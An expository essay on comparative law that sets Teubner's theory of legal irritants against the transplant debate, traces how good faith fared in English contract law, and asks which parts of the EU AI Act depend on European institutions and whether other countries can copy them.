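# Legal irritants and the export of the EU's AI rules

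## What is a legal irritant, and how does it differ from a legal transplant?

When a country outside the European Union adopts the EU's rules on artificial intelligence (AI), those rules have to work with courts, regulators and industries that differ from the ones the drafters had in mind. Scholars of comparative law, who compare the laws of different countries, have long asked what happens to borrowed rules and to the country that borrows them. The question became more important in practice in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act, a regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and places its main requirements on the riskier ones.

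EU rules can spread abroad by two routes, both called the "Brussels effect". The term originally referred to legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory about why businesses comply with EU rules, according to an article in the Network Law Review. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied it to the proposed AI Act. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies change the products they offer outside the EU in response to EU rules. In a de jure Brussels effect, those rules influence the law that other jurisdictions adopt. Two of the Act's provisions also apply directly to companies abroad, without either effect, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* points out.

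The theory of legal irritants concerns the de jure route, the only one that puts a new rule into another country's law. Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar and sociologist then teaching at the London School of Economics, proposed the term in *Legal Irritants* (1998). He argued that a foreign rule always sets off changes in domestic law and in the parts of society closely tied to that law, and that the rule itself acquires a new meaning in the process. His test case was the continental principle of good faith, which a 1993 EU directive on consumer contracts had brought into English law. Britain had to adopt that rule because it was a member state, whereas a country that copies the AI Act does so by choice.

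### The quarrel over transplants

The older term, "legal transplant", means a rule or institution that moves from one legal system to another. According to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und -transformation*, Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the metaphor almost simultaneously in 1974. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, calls it a makeshift term, badly suited to the gradual way law usually spreads. The term has remained in use, though scholars still disagree about what it describes.

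In *Legal Transplants*, the Scottish legal historian Watson (1974) challenged the belief that a society and its law are closely connected. He pointed to one set of rules on the property of married couples, which passed from the Visigoths into the law of the Iberian peninsula, then from Spain to California, and from there to other western American states. He concluded that borrowing is the main source of legal change, because lawyers need authority for their decisions and would rather adopt an existing solution than invent one. On this view, a rule needs very little connection to the society that adopts it.

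Teubner agrees with much of this. He accepts that national laws are no longer closely tied to national cultures, and that lawyers in different countries now take part in something like a single worldwide conversation, which explains why so many transfers happen quickly. His main objection is that a legal system usually turns to a foreign rule under some pressure from outside the law, and a theory that ignores this pressure cannot explain the borrowing. Watson's evidence also comes largely from private law. The comparative lawyer William Ewald had studied legal change in the American Revolution and found, in Teubner's summary, that Watson's thesis roughly held for private law but failed for public law, which politics had transformed. The AI Act is regulatory law, not the private law that supplies Watson's best evidence.

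Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer at the Sorbonne, denied that legal transplants occur at all. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'*, Legrand (1997) defines a rule as words together with the meaning that interpreters give them. He argues that this meaning depends on assumptions interpreters get from their schooling, language and history. On his account, an English child is a common lawyer in the making long before thinking of law school. When another country adopts the words of a rule, its interpreters give them a different meaning, so the country ends up with a different rule.

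Watson (2001), in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe*, replied that he had never expected a borrowed rule to operate exactly as it did at home, and that nobody would. He compared it to a tomato seedling that one gardener raises and another buys. The buyer plants it in different soil and sunlight, where it may flourish or wither. Legrand, he thought, would have to deny that it was still the same plant. The reply is fair, and it reduces much of the dispute to a question of what to call the same rule. But anyone exporting a rule also wants to know which local conditions will determine how it fares, and for that Watson advised studying the history of each legal system.

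Teubner thinks Legrand's theory is no more help to someone trying to transfer a rule. He likes its attention to how lawyers in the receiving country reinterpret the foreign text. But he objects that if every rule reflects a whole culture, nobody can say which features of the culture matter for a given rule. The theory also has trouble explaining the many transfers among Western countries that went quickly and smoothly. Finally, it treats a national culture as a single whole, with almost unbridgeable gaps between the legal cultures of two countries but none between law and the economy, or law and science, within one country. Teubner thinks these gaps within a country matter at least as much.

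Kahn-Freund, a German-British specialist in comparative and labour law, had suggested a way past this impasse more than twenty years earlier. His *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) compares transplanting a kidney with fitting a carburettor. A surgeon has to ask whether the patient's body will reject the kidney, but it would be ridiculous to ask whether a car will reject a carburettor. He places foreign rules on a range from "mechanical", like the carburettor, to "organic", like the kidney. International standards for a shipowner's liability are near the mechanical end, where the only worry is whether the draftsman has inserted them properly.

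In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu listed climate, religion, trade, manners and the form of government as factors that tie a law to its country. Kahn-Freund thought that industrial life had evened out most of these differences. Even divorce law, which might seem closely tied to local culture, had recently moved from Australia and New Zealand to England. In his view, political power now pushed rules towards the organic end: whether a country was a democracy, how its constitution divided decisions between ministers and judges, and how far organised interests such as unions and employers shared in making the law. He objected on these grounds to Britain's import of American rules on collective labour relations.

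Teubner keeps Kahn-Freund's line but uses it to measure a rule's ties to more than politics. He saw the emphasis on politics as a product of the early 1970s, a time of Cold War and high hopes for government planning. Some rules depend on a country's political system, but others depend on its economy, technology, science or health sector, and those ties can obstruct a transfer just as effectively.

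### Why common rules may produce new differences

The idea of a legal irritant conflicts with two related beliefs that most comparative lawyers held at the time. The first, the convergence thesis, is that the economies and societies of industrial countries are growing alike, which makes uniform law both possible and desirable. The second, functional equivalence, is that countries with different legal traditions face the same problems and solve them with different doctrines. Kahn-Freund leaned towards the convergence thesis, except in politics, and remarked that blocks of flats looked much alike in Manchester and Leningrad.

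Teubner took his counter-evidence from political economy, especially David Soskice's work on production regimes. A production regime is the set of interlocking institutions that shape how a country's firms raise money, who controls them, how they deal with employees and one another, and who sets technical standards. In Germany, firms coordinated largely through business associations and long-term relations between companies, banks and workers. Britain and the United States relied more on markets, with government rules playing a secondary role. Despite world trade and the European common market, these differences had persisted over the previous thirty years and seemed to have grown.

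If that is right, functional equivalence fails too, because courts in the two kinds of economy do not face the same problems. A judge who applies a shared rule to long-standing supply partnerships will make different law out of it than a judge who applies it to short-term bargains between rivals. This is why Teubner wrote in his subtitle that unifying law "ends up in new divergences".

The claim is more modest than the subtitle suggests. Teubner grants that Europe is moving towards unity, and in a footnote he calls it more realistic to expect convergence and divergence to increase together. He finds the main conditions for convergence within the legal system and those for divergence in its links with other fields. His argument also holds only if the research on types of capitalism does, and some of that research was still unpublished when he wrote. Peter Hall and Soskice evidently saw the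 connection, since they reprinted the English essay in *Varieties of Capitalism*, their collection on the subject. The reprint is listed in the publication record of the German version, Teubner (2001), in *Rechtsirritationen*.

AI has revived hopes of legal uniformity. Supporters of the AI Act have presented it as the likely global standard. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) contrasts this expectation with a view of the Act as one approach among several, which will interact with foreign rules in a more cooperative and open-ended way.

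### What the foreign rule disturbs

Teubner considers the transplant metaphor misleading because it implies that a transferred rule stays the same and that the receiving legal system can only reject or integrate it. English commentators on good faith had split along these lines, with some fearing practical mischief and others hoping for a cure for excessive formalism. Both camps assumed that they knew what good faith would be once it arrived. Teubner argued that nobody could know, because its meaning in England would emerge from the process that its arrival set off.

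Teubner uses "irritation" partly for the annoyance of tradition-minded lawyers, but chiefly for the disturbance of what he calls binding arrangements. A binding arrangement is a lasting link between a legal institution and one other part of society, in which each side keeps its own logic. The idea draws on systems theory, the sociology of Niklas Luhmann. Modern societies have specialised fields such as law, the economy, politics and science, and people in each field handle events in its own terms. When a company buys a machine, lawyers see a valid contract that would settle a dispute, and managers see a transaction with costs and returns. A court can declare the contract void, but it cannot decide what the company will then find profitable.

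Teubner describes the ties between law and society in four theses:

1. The ties are selective. Large areas of law touch social life only when a particular dispute comes to court, and here he speaks of loose coupling. In other areas the rules depend on continuing processes outside the law, such as standard-setting by industry, and the coupling is tight.
2. Each tie attaches to a fragment of society. A rule on strikes may depend on politics and a rule on supply contracts on the economy, but no rule hangs on the culture as a whole.
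3. The ties link things that remain different. Law and social custom were once largely identical. A contract and a business deal now happen at the same moment and still belong to separate histories, and they need only be compatible.
4. The two sides evolve separately. Judges develop contract law out of statutes and earlier cases, while firms change their practices for commercial reasons. Each side keeps disturbing the other, and neither controls where the other goes.

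On this account, law is more autonomous than Legrand allowed but more dependent on society than Watson did. Lawyers develop most law independently of the rest of society, so the few close ties that remain matter a great deal.

### How irritation works

Suppose a country copies an EU rule that requires makers of hiring software to manage the risks of their products.

Lawyers in the adopting country must first fit the duty into the distinctions they already use. They have to decide whether a breach gives a rejected applicant a claim for damages or only exposes the software's maker to a fine, and who counts as the maker once an employer has altered the software. They will look for answers in domestic statutes, precedents and habits of argument, so the duty's legal content may change even if its wording stays the same.

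The software firms, if they notice the rule at all, treat it as a matter of cost and competition. One might hire a consultant to produce the paperwork, another might leave the market, and a third might rewrite its contracts so that employers carry the risk. The text of the rule does not determine how a firm responds. In Teubner's terms, people in the other field reconstruct the legal signal in their own language, which sets off a new series of events.

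These reactions then come back to the courts, which must decide whether the rewritten contracts are valid and whether the consultant's paperwork counts as compliance. Their rulings change the firms' calculations again. This cycle slows down only when lawyers and firms have each settled into a stable way of dealing with the rule. Teubner calls these stable points "eigenvalues", a mathematical term for results that stay the same when an operation is repeated. He uses the term loosely, without proposing a way to measure them, and he calls the balance preliminary.

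Teubner names three possible outcomes when a foreign rule is supposed to change a binding arrangement. The receiving side may reject the rule, the rule may destroy the arrangement, or the two sides may keep irritating each other until the rule has become something fundamentally different. He also allows for indifference, where business carries on as before. Transferring the rule intact would require a matching change in the other field at the same time, which is hard to arrange. Teubner takes from Soskice the point that a government can fairly easily dismantle the associations through which firms coordinate, but building them where they are missing takes far more time and effort. A parliament that copies a rule dependent on such associations may therefore have to wait a long time for them to develop.

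The theory allows so many outcomes that it rules out rather little. It mainly excludes the possibility that a rule will enter a tight arrangement and keep working exactly as it did at home, which even Watson did not expect. The narrower claim, that the process rarely brings legal systems closer together, is the one that could be proved wrong. Teubner based it on a single worked example, which was still largely a forecast in 1998.

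Where coupling is loose, Teubner expects transfer to be comparatively easy, since no other field has to change along with the law. He still rejects the comparison with a carburettor, because judges must fit even a technical rule into their own style of reasoning and way of connecting cases. He thinks Legrand is right about this part of the process. The French civil code of 1804 illustrates how far the results can diverge. The Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code of 1865 were largely translations of it. Graziadei recounts how, in France, an article on damage caused by things in a person's custody grew into a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault), although its wording made this unlikely. Neither Italy nor the Netherlands followed, and courts outside France often kept closer to the letter of the code than French courts did.

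## What happened to good faith in English law, and was Teubner right?

Teubner regarded good faith as the main link between private law and a country's production regime, so he expected it to change a great deal when it entered English law. In continental contract law, good faith is a standard of conduct. According to Hesselink's *The Concept of Good Faith* (2010), it usually means that each party must take the other's interests into account.

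English judges had refused to adopt a general duty of good faith. In Walford v Miles (1992), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, would not enforce even an express agreement to negotiate in good faith. Lord Ackner called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" and asked how a seller could know when he was free to walk away. Some English lawyers advertised the refusal. Kötz's *The Jurisdiction of Choice* discusses a 2007 brochure recommending English law to businesses, in which the Lord Chancellor credited the law's predictability to the absence of any general duty of good faith. English courts instead dealt with different kinds of unfairness through separate rules.

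British regulations of 1994 copied the good faith test in the 1993 Directive 93/13/EEC almost word for word. Under this test, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it tilts the contract significantly against the consumer. The test does not cover contracts between businesses, individually negotiated terms, or plainly worded terms that set the price or define the main subject of the contract.

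### Good faith and two kinds of economy

Section 242 of the German Civil Code of 1900 is a single sentence that obliges a debtor to perform as good faith and ordinary usage require. Judges came to use it to add duties that the contract did not mention, to stop a party from abusing a right, and to rewrite a contract after circumstances had changed. Professors sorted the decisions into groups of similar cases and built them into a system, which judges then used. By the late 1990s the leading commentary had more than 500 pages on this section.

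Teubner argued that this case law suited Germany's economy of long-term relations, in which employees also had considerable independence. Such arrangements make long-term projects possible, but they carry risks. A customer can squeeze a supplier that has built a factory around its orders, and an employee whom nobody supervises can slack off. German courts reduced these risks by deriving duties from good faith. The British economy, in his account, differed at every point:

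| Part of the economy | Germany, with the duties courts derived from good faith | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Long-term funding; owners, companies and banks owe one another loyalty and information | Short time horizons, but more room for risky ventures |
| Labour | Unions with an important role; employees owe loyalty, managers owe care | Weak unions; top managers control the firm alone |
| Relations between firms | Lasting supply networks; partners must cooperate and renegotiate if circumstances change | Strong competition, which limits cooperation |
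| Standards and standard terms | Business associations set them, partly in talks with government and other interest groups; courts enforce and correct the results | Markets or public authorities set them; associations have a small role |

Teubner expected British business to treat German-style duties with "cool indifference", since it had few of the partnerships they were meant to support. He saw other dangers in Britain: steep hierarchies inside firms, and powerful companies with dependent suppliers. Good faith would disturb this economy only if judges turned it into a prohibition on abuse. He made four forecasts:

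1. English judges would reason from types of situation, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, and would not build a German-style system of doctrine.
2. Good faith would limit the power of dominant firms and managers, much as constitutional rights limit governments, and would not oblige the parties to cooperate.
3. Judges would have to set standards of fairness themselves, because British associations rarely negotiated standard terms that a court could accept as a fair compromise.
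4. Courts in different countries would reach widely different results, even in cases that looked the same.

### How English judges reason about good faith

The House of Lords first interpreted the new test in Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank (2001). The bank's standard loan agreement let it keep charging interest after a court had given judgment against a borrower and allowed payment by instalments. One couple had borrowed about £3,440. A court ordered them to pay off £3,953 at £4.18 a month, which would have taken 78 years, while interest continued to build up. Lord Bingham found this unacceptable, but he attributed it to missing safeguards in court procedure, and the Lords held that the term itself was fair.

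In the judgment, which Legal Guide's *Mortgage Clauses* reprints, Bingham defined good faith as "fair and open dealing". Terms should be clear and contain no traps, and a supplier should not exploit a customer's poverty, inexperience or weak bargaining position. He insisted that this was not a technical concept and that British lawyers had known something like it since Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge. He then considered what a typical borrower and a typical bank would expect from such a loan. This is close to Teubner's forecast of a broad principle combined with a careful look at one type of deal, with no doctrine in between.

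Judges reasoned the same way about good faith clauses that businesses had written themselves. Piers compares two such cases in *Good Faith in English Law*. In Petromec v Petroleo Brasileiro, the parties had promised to negotiate in good faith over the extra cost of upgrading an oil vessel. The Court of Appeal thought the promise could bind them, partly because a court could work out the cost. In BBC Worldwide v Bee Load (2007), the High Court refused to enforce a promise to discuss an extension of time in good faith, because the clause gave judges no criteria for deciding whether a party had kept it.

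The contrast with Germany is weaker than Teubner suggested, however. Kötz points out that German judges also use distinct rules for distinct problems, and that only a poor advocate would simply cite section 242 and ask for justice. He thinks the reference to good faith in a German judgment is often a convention of style. If he is right, Teubner correctly forecast how English judges would write, but judges in the two countries may be doing much the same thing.

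### A limit on power or a duty to cooperate?

Braganza v BP Shipping (2015) is the best match for Teubner's forecast about private power, and it had nothing to do with the directive. A ship's engineer had disappeared at sea. Under his contract, his widow would receive no death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that BP could not rely on this conclusion. Lady Hale reasoned that a party with the power to make such a decision has a conflict of interest, so judges should review the decision much as they would a public authority's. They should ask whether the company considered the relevant matters, ignored the irrelevant ones and reached a rational result.

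Teubner had forecast this borrowing from the law that restrains governments. But the sources of Braganza are almost entirely domestic. The standard of review comes from a 1948 case about a town's conditions for opening cinemas on Sundays, and English judges had been limiting contractual discretion in shipping and lending disputes for years. Piers quotes a 1996 construction case in which Bingham suggested that an employer with power to rule on both its own rights and the contractor's might owe a more demanding duty of good faith than English law usually recognised. Braganza supports Teubner's view of where British contract law would come under strain, but it is poor evidence that a foreign rule caused the change.

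A duty to cooperate, which Teubner had not expected, appeared two years earlier. In *Yam Seng Pte Limited v. International Trade Corporation Limited*, Leggatt (2013) implied a duty of good faith into a contract to distribute Manchester United toiletries. Glover (2013) explains in *Can you imply good faith into agreements made under English Law?* that the deal was long-term and required the parties to communicate and cooperate. Leggatt did not consider the duty foreign to English law, and he called the traditional English hostility to good faith in the performance of contracts "misplaced" (quoted in Jones Day's *Towards an Implied Duty of Good Faith Under English Law*, 2013). According to Building Law Monthly's *Good faith in the performance of a contract*, his reasoning did not extend to negotiations, so Walford remained good law.

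Foreign influence is easier to find here than in Braganza. Leggatt mentioned the unfair terms regulations as one route by which good faith had already entered English law. *Good Faith and the Ubiquity of the ‘Relational’ Contract* attributes much of the attention his judgment received to the prospect of a common European contract law. Yet the result of that influence was closer to the German duties than to a prohibition. Teubner seems to have relied too heavily on national averages. Even in a market-driven economy, some firms depend on a long-term partner, and a judge who looks closely at such a relationship may find duties like those German courts found.

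A duty to cooperate can also restrain the stronger party. In Bates v Post Office (2019), the High Court implied a duty of good faith into the Post Office's contracts with subpostmasters, who ran local branches. The Post Office had pursued them for shortfalls recorded by a faulty computer system. The judge regarded the contracts as long-term cooperative relationships. They were also a clear example of the situation that worried Teubner, in which small businesses depend on a powerful organisation.

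The Court of Appeal was more cautious about good faith. In MSC v Cottonex (2016), a shipping line kept charging a cotton seller for containers that the buyer had refused to collect, until the bill far exceeded the containers' value. Leggatt had limited the charges partly on the basis of good faith. On appeal, Lord Justice Moore-Bick limited them on more established grounds and warned that parties would use a general principle of good faith to undermine their agreements as often as to support them.

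### Who decides what is fair?

Teubner thought British judges distrusted terms that a whole trade used. His evidence was a 1983 case about defective cabbage seed, in which the Lords struck down a limit on the merchant's liability although, or partly because, every seed merchant had a similar one. Judges in the later consumer cases were more receptive to trade practice. In First National, Bingham counted it in the bank's favour that more than 30 other lenders charged interest after judgment and that none of their clauses told borrowers about the relief a court could grant.

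The Supreme Court went further in ParkingEye v Beavis (2015). Barry Beavis had left his car for 2 hours and 56 minutes in a free car park with a two-hour limit, and the operator demanded £85. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the majority observed that such charges were common and that the trade association's code required operators to justify a charge only if it exceeded £100. Operators had good reason to join the association, since the government gave drivers' details only to members of an accredited body with an enforced code. So a British court did rely on an association's standards, although the state had put pressure on operators to follow them.

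Lord Toulson, the only dissenter, pointed out that a driver who came back within the hour for a forgotten phone would also owe £85. He thought the majority had replaced the consumer's judgment of a reasonable term with their own (Hyde, 2015, *Are Parking Default Charges Unfair?*). On that view, Teubner was half right, because the judges set the standard but took much of it from the market.

He had also assumed that the task would fall mainly to judges because the regulators' procedures had serious defects. But since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a business has used unfair consumer terms, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

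### Has the law converged or diverged?

In First National, Bingham accepted that the member states had no common concept of good faith, but he found the wording of the test clear and saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice what it meant. In Beavis, the Supreme Court took its test from the Court of Justice's judgment in Aziz (2013), a Spanish mortgage case. Under that test, judges must ask whether a supplier who dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Hyde thinks that the Supreme Court put First National aside by adopting this test. On this point English law moved towards the common European test, which is evidence against Teubner.

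The results may still differ from country to country. Under Aziz, national judges keep considerable discretion, and they measure imbalance mainly against the rules that national law would apply if the contract didn't cover the point. The same clause can therefore deprive a consumer of a legal right in one country but not in another. Differences between national laws are enough to explain this divergence, without reference to the production regime.

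The best-documented differences between English and German contract law existed before the directive came into force. Kötz describes how German courts award damages for a breach of trust during negotiations, whereas English courts follow Walford. German judges also consult earlier negotiations when they interpret a written contract, and English judges generally do not. Kötz suspects that English commercial lawyers care more about certainty. Teubner predicted new divergences, so the survival of old ones is weaker support for his forecast.

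Brexit has removed one pressure towards uniformity. The fairness test is now in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. New rulings of the Court of Justice have not bound British courts since the end of 2020, and the highest of those courts may depart from older rulings such as Aziz. Outside consumer law, the Supreme Court repeated in Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines (2021) that English law has no general principle of good faith in contracting, and this was still so in 2025. If English and continental law now diverge, Brexit will be an obvious alternative to Teubner's explanation.

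### Objections to the theory

Teubner's theory rules out little beyond perfect copying, so critics can complain that no outcome in England would have refuted it. The best reply is that his forecasts for England were specific enough to fail, and the one about cooperation partly did. But he derived those forecasts mainly from research on the two economies and on English legal style. From the general theory of irritation, he could predict only that some kind of change would occur. His earlier work had met a similar difficulty. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, Blankenburg rejected Teubner's claim that law was evolving from substantive rules towards regulating procedures, because new procedures had repeatedly brought more substantive rules with them.

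The contrast between two types of capitalism may also be too coarse. Teubner grouped Britain with the United States, yet the American Uniform Commercial Code imposes good faith on every contract it covers. His coordinated group consisted mainly of Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, but Hesselink also finds general good faith clauses in the codes of France, Italy, Greece and Portugal. Teubner could answer that he was forecasting how judges would use good faith, and that American judges may apply the same words differently. He did expect English courts to follow other common-law countries in their style of reasoning. That answer is sound but incomplete without evidence of how American courts use good faith. Teubner has not given up the typology. In *Expanding Europe’s conflicts-law constitution* (2025), he still wanted EU law to accommodate Europe's varieties of capitalism.

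*Good Faith* (2002) argues that debates in Europe and America draw on a small stock of paired arguments, such as freedom of contract against responsibility for others, or flexibility against the danger of arbitrary judges. It adds that these arguments depend much less on context than they appear to. Moore-Bick's warning in Cottonex is one of them. If lawyers everywhere repeat the same arguments, the local economy may explain less than Teubner thought. However, shared arguments do not determine which side wins. Ackner's worries about uncertainty prevailed in England, while German courts protected trust between negotiators, so something other than the arguments must explain the difference.

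Finally, "irritant" may be just one more metaphor. The comparative lawyer Esin Örücü has proposed another, "transposition", from the rewriting of music in a new key. "Irritant" is also easy to misunderstand. Piers reports the view that good faith need not be an irritant in the common law and could even make it more consistent. That view uses "irritant" to mean a nuisance, but in Teubner's sense a rule that made English law more consistent would still be an irritant. The term adds a reason to look for changes outside the courts as well as in them, though judgments alone cannot settle whether those changes took place.

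A real test would compare decisions on one standard clause, such as a charge for late payment, across several countries since the 1990s. Researchers would first have to set aside differences that follow from national default rules. If the remaining decisions agreed, or differed in ways unrelated to how each economy is organised, Teubner's account of good faith would be wrong. He also held that good faith would strongly disturb British business once judges used it as a prohibition. Evidence that firms kept the same terms and habits after courts and regulators began to challenge them would count against him. Regulators' files would be a good place to look, since Lord Steyn observed in First National that collective challenges by regulators changed standard contracts more effectively than individual lawsuits did.

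## Which parts of the EU AI Act depend on European institutions?

The good faith test entered English law as a few lines that any judge could apply. The AI Act is much longer, with 113 articles and 13 annexes, and it assigns work to the European Commission, 27 national governments, private standards bodies and testing firms. *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) suggests that other countries might struggle to reproduce this network. But some of the Act's duties depend on it far more than others.

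### Why the EU regulated AI as a product

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It has no general power to protect fundamental rights, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives it a broad power to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. The AI Act rests mainly on that article. An expert group convened by the Commission had recommended an approach built on principles and rights, but the Commission chose the product safety model that the EU uses for lifts, toys and medical devices. According to Almada, this model was attractive because experienced institutions could enforce the Act and because EU product safety law had already influenced manufacturers around the world.

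Under this model, legislators set "essential requirements" in general terms. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer or an outside body checks that the product meets them. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products once they are on sale and can order a recall.

The Act sorts AI systems by purpose. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, or reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It classes two other groups as high-risk: AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and AI for certain uses in eight listed fields, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Most other systems face few duties, mainly about transparency. Chatbot makers, for example,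 must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation and logs, design them for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies that use these systems have lighter duties, mainly to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

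Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers must document these models, summarise their training data for the public and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers directly. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

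### Who decides whether a system complies?

Makers of most high-risk systems in the eight listed fields, including hiring software, may carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Makers of biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, may do so only if they follow published standards or specifications. Otherwise, they must use an outside assessor, usually a private organisation, whose competence a national authority must first approve. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that medical device law requires.

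The Act relies heavily on technical standards, because it rarely specifies how accurate a system or how representative its data must be. The Commission has asked two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst therefore call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft interior. They expect the standards to become the rules that companies follow in practice. CEN and CENELEC had not finished the standards when Kaminski and Selbst wrote.

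Europe's standards bodies are private, but European law gives them a public role that their American counterparts lack. The Commission requests the standards and can write its own specifications if they fall short. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. A country that copies the Act's reference to "standards" does not acquire these legal arrangements by doing so.

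Each member state picks its own market surveillance authority. In early plans, Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose data protection authorities. Kaminski and Selbst expect enforcement to vary with the expertise and values of these bodies. If it does, the Act will produce some of the divergence Teubner described inside the EU before any other country copies it.

The Act also relies on other European law to define the rights it protects and to provide remedies. Providers must reduce risks to fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't spell out what those rights are or how AI might affect them, so lawyers have to consult the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the cases on it. The Act also gives injured people no right to sue. If a hiring system unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and may be entitled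 to an explanation. For any other remedy, the applicant must turn to laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data.

### High-risk duties that do not yet apply

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Systems in the eight listed fields now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason for the delay.

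The amendment left the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. For machinery, the Act's high-risk regime overlapped with the separate regulation on machines, so legislators largely replaced it with a plan to write similar requirements into that regulation. The Act therefore did not fit smoothly into existing product law even within the EU.

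Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the delay only gives the EU more time and that the high-risk rules still demand too much. The delay also matters to anyone who copies those rules now. A judge abroad who has to apply a copied high-risk duty will have the EU text but no record of how European companies comply with it or how regulators enforce it. In *Beavis*, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court could borrow a test for good faith from the Court of Justice.

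### Will companies and countries follow the Act?

Bradford's theory sets out when companies will apply EU rules outside the EU. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists its five conditions. Scholars have found reasons to think that the Act meets each of them, and reasons for doubt:

| Condition | Reasons to think the Act meets it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Market size: companies want to enter the EU market | The EU has more than 400 million inhabitants, and global companies already serve them | US and Chinese companies might still ignore the Act |
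| Regulatory capacity: the EU can design and impose its rules | It has decades of experience with product safety and has hired AI experts | National authorities differ in expertise and resources |
| Stringency: a product that meets EU rules will likely satisfy other countries | The rules for high-risk systems are strict | The rules for most other systems are light, and other countries may protect rights more strictly |
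| Inelasticity: regulation does not greatly reduce demand | Buyers of some AI products are likely to accept higher costs | Some products may lose buyers if compliance makes them dearer or less useful |
| Non-divisibility: separate versions for the EU are impractical | Separate versions can require changes early in development and two sets of software to maintain | Makers already tailor many systems, such as government software, to each customer |

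In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the Act. They thought companies were especially likely to sell EU-compliant medical devices and some EU-compliant worker management systems outside the EU, and less likely to do so with credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They expected de jure spread above all among the EU's close trading partners, because incompatible rules for high-risk systems would hinder trade. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-inspired rules.

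Much of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast remains untested because it concerned high-risk duties that still do not apply. They did foresee that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models. Their expectation about China looks less accurate, since in Almada's assessment China had largely followed its own regulatory path by March 2025.

Teubner's thesis applies mainly to the de jure half of the forecast, because no foreign legal system adopts a rule when a company sells EU-compliant software everywhere. But the de facto effect can lead a country to import the rule later because, according to Bradford, companies that already follow EU rules often lobby their own governments to adopt similar ones. Teubner accused Watson of ignoring this kind of pressure from outside the law.

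### The case against copying the Act

Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that success in spreading the Act could undermine the values the EU wants it to promote, a problem they called a "side effect". Product safety law treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This works for a lift that might fall but badly for harm to privacy or equality, which may be hard to measure or may build up from many small intrusions. The Act also leaves engineers and standards committees to turn rights into technical requirements. If the world accepts compliance with the Act as proof that a system respects rights, people may not notice what the requirements leave out until someone is harmed.

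Almada and Radu expected the Act's rules to spread mainly through companies' products. Most other countries' parliaments don't face the limits on the EU's powers, so they can add individual rights to the product safety rules. However, a country with little expertise might copy the Act with all its gaps.

For that last group of countries, Almada and Radu's argument conflicts with Teubner's. They assume that the Act's form and its weaknesses will be copied intact, whereas Teubner expects lawyers and companies in the receiving country to remake it. The result could be better or worse than Almada and Radu feared. A country whose courts readily enforce constitutional rights against private companies might get more protection from the copied text than the EU does. A country without anything like the GDPR might get much less, because the Act relies on other EU laws to provide individual remedies.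 Almada and Radu identify a real weakness in the text, but we cannot tell from the text alone how much harm it will do abroad.

In his later chapter, Almada puts more weight on the obstacles to copying the Act. He argues that it relies on particular features of the EU's institutions and reflects political compromises that other countries have no reason to share. The rules for general-purpose models, for instance, came out of a dispute in which France and Germany wanted to protect local start-ups. A government that lacks expertise may be tempted to copy the Act to benefit from the EU's regulatory work, but then be unable to enforce it. Almada still expects the Act to be influential, though less so than the GDPR.

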